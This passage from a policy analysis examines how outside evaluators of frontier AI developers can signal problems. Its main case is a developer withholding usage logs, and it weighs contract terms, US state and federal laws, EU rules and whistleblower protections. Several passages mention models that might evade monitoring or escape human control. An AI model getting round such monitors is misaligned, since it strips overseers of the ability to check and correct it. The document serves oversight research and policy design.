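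The procedure may also make employees less candid. Because OpenAI chooses whom Apollo interviews, a request to confirm a specific account may make it easy to work out who gave that account.

### The other three assessors

The publicly known terms for METR, Transluce and Goodfire mostly concern access. In passages that thezvi quoted, OpenAI wrote that METR would set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI still had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, Mother Jones reported, and in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team.

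Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The service may be useful, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models, so if Goodfire stopped work, outsiders could infer little about whether OpenAI's safety claims were true.

### What happens if the work stops early

Apollo's summary describes what Apollo will publish when its work is done. The summary doesn't cover what either side can say if Apollo withdraws after two months, or if OpenAI ends the pilot. OpenAI's announcement includes protocols for resolving disputes and for publication and responsible disclosure periods, so the full agreement may well cover this.

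Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work seems broad enough to cover an early exit, since "OpenAI refused us the records, so we stopped" clearly describes a limitation. But a careful verifier would want to settle three questions before a dispute makes them harder to resolve: whether the right continues after the contract ends, whether it can publish an unfinished report, and whether it must wait for OpenAI to review its announcement.

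Outsiders may not notice if the pilot ends early. Apollo announced that it would last four months but, according to UA.News, did not say when it would start. Without a start date, outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is late, cancelled or still on schedule.

### What evaluators asked for

Many evaluators had set out their own terms before these agreements existed. On 18 September, researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It now has more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

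The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control. They accepted redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. They also asked developers to narrow their nondisclosure agreements and let evaluators disclose the terms of the work. Apollo's right to explain its conditions and METR's right to dispute redactions meet much of these requests.

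Other parts of the letter go further than the known agreements. The signatories wanted evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with a developer's board and one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. They also wanted protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering finding. A right to publish is less useful if the developer can respond by suing a small nonprofit or cutting off its income.

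The letter ruled out evaluators that a developer owns or does significant other business with. According to an account in The Information that thezvi cited, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone ahead, Goodfire could not have met this condition.

The signatories gave the voluntary standard AEF-1 as an example of terms that others could adopt, so that each evaluator would not have to invent its own. But an evaluator that adopts AEF-1 cannot make a developer accept it. The signatories also cite SecureBio's principles as an example of early adoption, yet SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model and still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

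Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that better publication rights for verifiers are enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She concluded that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

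Her argument is strongest for broad claims, such as that a model poses very little risk. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same evidence, and a reader who sees only their conclusions can't tell who is right. Her argument matters less for the missing logs, because that claim is narrow. Anyone can understand that a verifier who hasn't seen a week of records can't rule out an unmonitored session in that week. Meta-transparency rights are therefore most useful for claims about specific facts.

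### The missing logs under two agreements

In the missing-logs case, the developer refuses to hand over usage logs for 8% of the quarter, and the verifier's options depend on which agreement it signed. The strict agreement uses the wording in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, and the developer refuses to approve any publication. The other agreement uses Apollo's terms. Both readings rely on published wording, so a lawyer with the full contracts might reach different answers.

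| Signal | Strict agreement | Apollo's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public resignation with reasons | The verifier can leave. Telling the public why would breach the contract. | It can probably tell the public that the developer withheld a week of logs. Revealing the unannounced product in them would be a breach. |
| Noisy withdrawal | An unrequested notice to a regulator would probably be a breach, even without facts. A notice required by law would not. | It can probably tell a regulator whatever it could tell the public. Passing on redacted details could be a breach. |
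| Private objection | It can tell the developer everything. Telling anyone else would be a breach. | The same. |
| Published dissent | Publishing without written approval would be a breach. | It can publish that it could not assess 8% of the quarter, and why. Including details that the developer had validly redacted would be a breach. |

Under the strict agreement, the verifier can safely object only in private. The developer already has the information, so telling its managers discloses nothing. The verifier might not be able to reach the directors, because nothing in the excerpts entitles it to meet the board. If the managers still refuse to hand over the logs, the verifier has no permitted next step.

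A verifier can resign, but it learned its reason for leaving through the work, so the agreement may stop it from giving that reason. It may also not be allowed to say that it has left. Even if the developer had publicly named it as an evaluator, the end of the engagement might not be public. A small organisation without a large legal budget would probably say nothing, so outsiders would not know that it had left.

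A notice to a regulator that contained only an agreed phrase would have a better chance of being allowed. The verifier could argue, as the SEC did for lawyers in 2002, that the phrase reveals no confidence. The developer could reply that the phrase is meant to convey the verifier's dissatisfaction, which is part of the verifier's confidential work product. If a law required the notice, the exception for disclosures required by law would allow it. A later section covers whether any law requires such a notice or protects a verifier that breaks its contract to send it.

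The strict agreement could let the verifier speak in two other cases. If the two-year limit applies and the refusal is not a trade secret, the verifier could describe the refusal two years later, when few people would still be using the model. The verifier could also speak once the developer had made the facts public, which a rule like the one for departing auditors would force the developer to do.

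Apollo's terms allow almost exactly the dissent that the case calls for. The verifier found the gap by comparing two sets of records, so it doesn't need the developer to attest to anything. It can write that it could not assess the claim for 8% of the quarter because the developer declined to provide the usage logs, and the developer cannot remove that sentence just because it is unfavourable.

The developer could ask the verifier to remove the dates of the missing week as commercially sensitive. The verifier could agree and add that this doesn't affect its conclusion. If the developer also wanted to remove the 8% figure, the verifier could explain that readers would no longer know how large the gap was. A developer that cared about its reputation might then prefer to leave the figure in.

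If the verifier had heard about the missing week only from an engineer and had no records to compare, it would need the developer's attestation to publish the point. It would also need attestation to publish the developer's reason for refusing, if an engineer mentioned the unannounced product in conversation.

Apollo's terms would not entitle the verifier to the logs. OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property, so a developer with the same right could withhold the logs without breaching the contract. The terms only ensure that refusing has public consequences for the developer.

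### Clauses to agree on before the work starts

The parties could settle most of these uncertainties in the contract. This would be easiest at the start, when the developer has no particular finding to suppress.

The most useful clause would be a fixed list of closing statements. When the work ends, for any reason, the verifier would choose one and publish it without further approval. The list could be short:

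- We confirmed the claim.
- We found evidence that contradicts the claim.
- We could not confirm the claim because the developer withheld evidence that we asked for.
- We could not confirm the claim because the evidence does not exist or we ran out of time.
- We stopped for reasons unrelated to the claim.

In the missing-logs case, the verifier would choose the third statement. It reveals nothing about the logs, so the developer could hardly object that it discloses a secret. The list would also distinguish a refusal to provide evidence from proof that a claim is false.

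Developers would have good reason to want the last statement to appear as often as possible. OPM Leasing, for example, passed off its lawyers' protest as a disagreement about fees. The verifier alone should therefore choose which statement appears. The developer could publish a reply beside it to protect itself from a verifier that was careless or held a grudge.

With an automatic notice, outsiders would know when an engagement had ended. The developer and verifier would announce the start of the work and its expected length, then announce its end within a fixed period, perhaps the four business days that US companies have to report an auditor's departure. The duty would also apply if the developer ended the work or didn't invite the verifier back for the next model.

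Developers could fairly object that a start date might reveal an unreleased model. But the notice would not have to name the model, and the parties could delay the notice until the release. With a delay, though, people may start using the model before they learn that its verifier left. A model that a developer uses only internally may never be released, so the contract would need a fixed date for the notice.

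A time limit would keep redactions made for temporary reasons from becoming permanent. The right limit depends on what the developer is protecting. Customers' personal data should stay out of a report permanently. A gap in a monitoring system should stay secret until the developer fixes it or a final deadline passes, so that the developer can't prolong the secrecy by leaving the gap open. Commercial information, such as the unannounced product in the missing logs, could be published when the product launches or after a set number of months. The two years in OpenAI's 2025 excerpt would be too long for most safety findings, since a developer can replace a model within months.

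Three smaller clauses would make the others harder to evade. The verifier's rights to speak should continue after the contract ends, whichever side ends it. The verifier should be free to answer questions from its successor. The developer should consent in advance to the verifier notifying a named regulator, and promise not to sue over any statement the contract permits.

Some developers would reject some of these clauses, and an evaluator that asks for more than its rivals may lose the work to them. Evaluators would have a better chance of getting the clauses accepted if they adopted them together, for example by writing them into AEF-1. But consultancies such as Accenture also do this work now, and a developer could turn to one that had not adopted the standard.

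## Whether an authority would receive the signal and act on it

A contract that allows a verifier to speak cannot make anyone respond. The rule for departing auditors and the SEC's 2002 proposal for lawyers both rely on a powerful recipient, the SEC.

Several governments now have laws for frontier AI. The table shows whether each rule requires an outside verifier, whether anyone must report that the verifier left or could not confirm a claim, and what the recipient of such a report could do.

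| Rule | Status | Outside verifier | Duty to report a departure or refusal | Recipient and its powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Not compulsory | None | The European Commission can demand information and access, order a recall and impose fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories promise one for the riskiest models, with exceptions | None, but a developer that used no outside evaluator must justify this | The Commission's AI Office, with the same powers behind it |
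| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Compulsory every year | None for a departure. A finished audit report becomes public | The state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, with criteria due by 2028 | Not compulsory | None | A state agency can end a verifier's official designation |
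| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, with a registry due by 2029 | Not compulsory | The auditor must list missing evidence, but only to the developer | A state agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not compulsory | None | A state office receives incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the US House | Compulsory | Published summaries mention none | The federal government could revoke a verifier's licence |
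| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Signatories promise one | No known duty | An overseer without legal power to enforce it |

### Illinois: a compulsory audit and an unannounced exit

Illinois comes closest to the system for company accounts. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the state's frontier AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

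The audits begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The framework has to cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its controls, so an audit could easily include a claim like the one in the missing-logs case.

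The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. It can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes, and can bind the auditor to confidentiality. A developer that feared exposing an unannounced product could let the auditor read the missing week of logs at the developer's office, so it would struggle to justify refusing outright.

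Suppose the developer refuses anyway, and the auditor describes the refusal in its report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The mere fact that it withheld some logs would be hard to redact on any of those grounds.

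In Illinois, an auditor's critical report will reach the public and the Attorney General only if the auditor stays to deliver it, because the 30 days start when the developer receives a report. Neither side has to tell the state if the auditor resigns first, so a resignation in protest may reach nobody. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer ends up with no audit, but a developer that quickly found a more compliant auditor would have met its duty.

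The report's required contents are also poorly suited to cases where evidence is missing. The auditor must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, but does not have to list what it requested and did not receive. The act has no counterpart to a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results.

The act's ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk may help more. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer would struggle to claim good faith if it told the public that its monitoring covered all internal use after its auditor had objected in writing that a week was missing. The auditor's private objection could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit. Only the Attorney General can bring one, and would first have to learn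 that the objection existed.

### California regulates the verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on the same day in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. Both provide for the supervision of verifiers but let developers operate without one. SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not make hiring a verifier a condition of operating in the state.

SB 813 creates the official status of "independent verification organization" for verifiers with proven expertise. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status and set up procedures for suspending an organisation that, for example, has conflicts of interest or keeps poor records. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. It need not report how many engagements ended early or why, although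 the annual report would be an easy place to include this.

AB 1405 is more useful to a verifier who is missing logs. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may check the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. Their reports must describe anything in the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any "material gaps" in their evidence or access. In the missing-logs case, a registered auditor would have to report that it had not seen logs for 8% of the quarter.

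California's AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to list missing evidence, but the auditor gives the report to the developer, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. The state agency can obtain information from an auditor only after someone alleges that the auditor has broken the rules. The agency might therefore be investigating the auditor that objected when it learns that the developer withheld records. Illinois publishes the auditor's report but doesn't require it to list missing evidence.

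AB 1405 addresses one of the conflicts that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' voluntary standard by barring anyone from negotiating for a job with a developer while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill, which California State Assembly's *AB 1405* describes, would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information unless the client consented, a court issued a subpoena or a regulator was making an inquiry. The final law drops this ban and leaves confidentiality to the contract, so auditors can speak if their contracts allow it.

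The agency can still write further standards of professional conduct for auditors, and could try to require auditors to notify it when they leave because a developer withheld evidence. A developer might challenge such a rule, since the law is meant to regulate auditors and the notice would mostly expose their clients.

### New York, the federal bill and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department examines banks and insurers, so it has experience demanding records from reluctant companies. But RAISE doesn't require an outside verifier, and a verifier's departure does not count as a safety incident, so the office would learn of a departure only if someone volunteered the information.

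The most ambitious proposal is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in early September. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan to require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

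According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports it, the bill would create two kinds of verifier. Licensed verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. A separate auditor would certify that the developer follows its framework. The missing-logs claim would mostly concern the auditor, since the dispute is over whether the monitoring ran as promised.

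PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, describes annual audits, with a redacted report published within 30 days. Developers would also have to publish a report with each new model and give a federal under secretary any details they left out, unredacted. An official who can compare the two versions is in a much better position than one who receives only the redacted text, as the Illinois Attorney General ordinarily would.

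The licence may matter more than the reports. According to Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". That would give verifiers a selfish reason to refuse doubtful claims, as the risk of lawsuits does for company auditors. It could also make them so cautious that they decline to confirm claims that are probably true. A regulator would then have to find the few serious refusals among many harmless ones.

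The White House Accord is the least demanding. Its signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump described this as an agreement to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. He said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor resigned in protest, the overseer could embarrass the developer but could not compel it to hand over any logs.

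### The European Union's general-purpose rules

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any recipient in the table. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use them on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The explanatory guide *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025) lists powers including requests for information, access to models and recalls. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

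The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks but lets them do the testing themselves. Developers can show that they comply by signing the more detailed Code of Practice or by other means. Signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

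Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report that covers these external evaluations. If no outside evaluator took part, the signatory must explain why it met one of the exceptions. This comes close to a duty to report a refusal, since a signatory whose only evaluator quit on the first day would probably have to give that explanation. But an evaluator that worked for three weeks and then left over missing logs would still have taken part, so the signatory could truthfully name it without mentioning how the work ended.

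The act also has channels for outside warnings, but none was made for verifiers. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A verifier could take its concerns to a panel member, but it would have to reveal facts its contract keeps confidential, and a week of missing logs might not count as a concrete risk.

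### When a certifying body refuses a certificate

Another part of the AI Act has almost exactly the rule that frontier testing lacks, but for *high-risk systems*, such as AI used in medical devices or to identify people by their faces. Some of these systems need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products before sale. Developers of many other high-risk systems, including most of those used in hiring, can assess their own.

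Under Article 45, a notified body that refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate must inform both its supervising authority and the other notified bodies. It also gives the developer a reasoned decision. A developer that applies for a certificate must declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere. Opinion shopping becomes difficult because every other notified body can learn that the first one refused.

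Article 45 requires a notified body to report every refusal, so reporting one doesn't single out a client. A refusal also matters because a developer that needs a certificate cannot lawfully sell the system without it. But Article 45 lists decisions about certificates, not applications that a developer abandons. A developer that expected a refusal could withdraw its application first, much as a company can dismiss an auditor that is about to resign.

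Article 45 does not cover general-purpose models, which the act regulates in a separate chapter, under the Commission, without certificates or notified bodies. If a company built a medical device on GPT-6 Astra and a notified body refused to certify it, the notice would concern the device and reveal little about whether OpenAI's safety claims for the model were true. Even for high-risk systems, this part of the law has had little use so far, because the EU postponed their main requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

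### Protection for a verifier that breaks its contract

Where no law requires a verifier to report, it may have to breach its nondisclosure agreement to warn an authority. Whistleblower laws sometimes protect people who do this, but legislators mostly wrote them for employees.

| Rule | What the person must be reporting | Does it cover outside verifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011 | A possible violation of securities law, to the SEC | Yes, as individuals |
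| Defend Trade Secrets Act, US federal law since 2016 | A suspected violation of any law, in confidence to an official | Yes, as individuals, but only against trade-secret claims |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | No, only employees who work on safety risks |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | An auditor's own failure to follow the rules | Only an auditor's employees, against the auditor |
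| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Probably not, only employees who work on safety risks |
| New York | RAISE has no whistleblower rules, but general labour law protects reports of violations and public dangers | Individual contractors, under the labour law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | A breach of the AI Act | Yes, including contractors' staff and the organisations they work for |
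| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | A violation of federal law involving AI, or a serious danger to the public | Yes, individual contractors |

Rule 21F-17 is the broadest American protection already in force. It forbids anyone to impede a person from talking to SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied it to privately held companies and, in a 2024 case against J.P. Morgan Securities, to agreements with clients as well as employees. The rule therefore seems to cover an evaluator's staff, even if the developer is privately held.

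An evaluator in the missing-logs case could use the rule if the developer had told investors that its monitoring covered all internal use and the evaluator suspected that this was false, but not merely because a model seemed dangerous. The SEC would also be an odd recipient, since its staff would want to know whether investors had been misled and might have little interest in whether a model had escaped its monitors.

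California's SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law, and Illinois's SB 315 deal with the right subject but protect a narrower group. In its summary of SB 53, the California Legislature described the older state law the bill built on as limits on what employers may do to employees. SB 315 defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition does not specify whose employee this must be, so an evaluator's staff could argue that they qualify because assessing such risks is their job. But the provision also requires developers to post notices in their workplaces and set up an internal complaints process, which suggests that lawmakers had the developer's own staff in mind.

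Federal legislators have shown some interest in closing this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, put independent verification and whistleblower protections in the same subtitle. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go beyond the state laws by covering independent contractors, but Congress has not passed it.

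Protecting individuals may not be enough, because an evaluator is mainly vulnerable as an organisation. If a METR employee reported a developer to the SEC, the developer could retaliate by not inviting METR to test its next model. Laws against dismissing or demoting a whistleblower don't prevent this. The EU directive comes closest to addressing it, because it also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower through work and forbids ending a contract early as a reprisal. But EU countries apply the directive through their own national laws, and an American evaluator with an American contract might not be able to rely on it.

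Signatories to the Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against evaluators who test a released model and publish in good faith. EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists several conditions, including that evaluators handle sensitive data responsibly and follow the developer's disclosure policy, which should ordinarily allow publication within 30 business days. The promise is part of the rules on monitoring models after release, so a verifier examining internal logs under a private contract would have trouble invoking it.

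Nearly all these protections also require the person reporting to have grounds to suspect a violation or a danger. A verifier who was refused logs knows only that the developer withheld them and that the safety claim remains unconfirmed. Illinois law would partly solve this from 2028, because a developer that withheld necessary records from its compulsory auditor would be breaking the act. The auditor would then have a violation to report, although it might still lack protection for reporting it.

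### Whether a regulator could use a coded warning

If a notice reveals no facts, the recipient has to do all the work of finding them. The objection to adopting noisy withdrawal in AI is that the recipients, unlike the SEC, may have neither the staff nor the powers to investigate.

Private verifiers are attractive partly because governments lack expertise of their own. An endorsement of the FRONTIER Act collected by Capitol Releases praised third-party evaluation as a way to "build capacity beyond exec branch scrambles". A regulator that relies on verifiers because it cannot judge a model itself will be least able to cope when a verifier leaves without explaining why. Illinois can charge developers for the cost of administering its act, so its agency could afford some specialists. But it would recruit from the same small pool as the evaluators and the developers, probably on lower pay.

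An agency that receives the signal may still lack the power to act on it. SB 315 gives the Illinois agency no express authority to demand a developer's logs or stop the developer from using a model. The agency must review the safety incidents that developers report, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public, which would include those from a resigned verifier. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A coded notice about one week of logs would fall far short of showing an imminent catastrophe.

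Supporters of notices to regulators can reply that such a notice could state the problem explicitly. An AI verifier's duty of secrecy comes mainly from a contract, which a statute could override for reports to a named authority. The verifier could then privately tell the authority that the developer had refused to supply the usage logs for a particular week, which sessions might be missing, and what reason the developer gave. Publishing most of these details would expose the unannounced product. The reports that auditors send the SEC under section 10A are confidential for similar reasons.

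An official also needs less expertise to act on a detailed report. If the report gives the dates of the missing logs, the official can request those logs and hire someone to compare them with the monitoring records. The European Commission could already make such a request, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Illinois has some of the rules needed to keep these reports secret. Its act exempts auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so lawmakers foresaw that officials might hold such documents. But the act neither requires auditors to send them to the state nor protects auditors that do.

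Private reports would not inform the public, and officials could ignore a report without anybody noticing. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to publish how many reports it received each year and how many led it to demand records. Illinois will start publishing anonymised totals of safety incidents in 2029 and could include the number of verifiers' reports in the same document.
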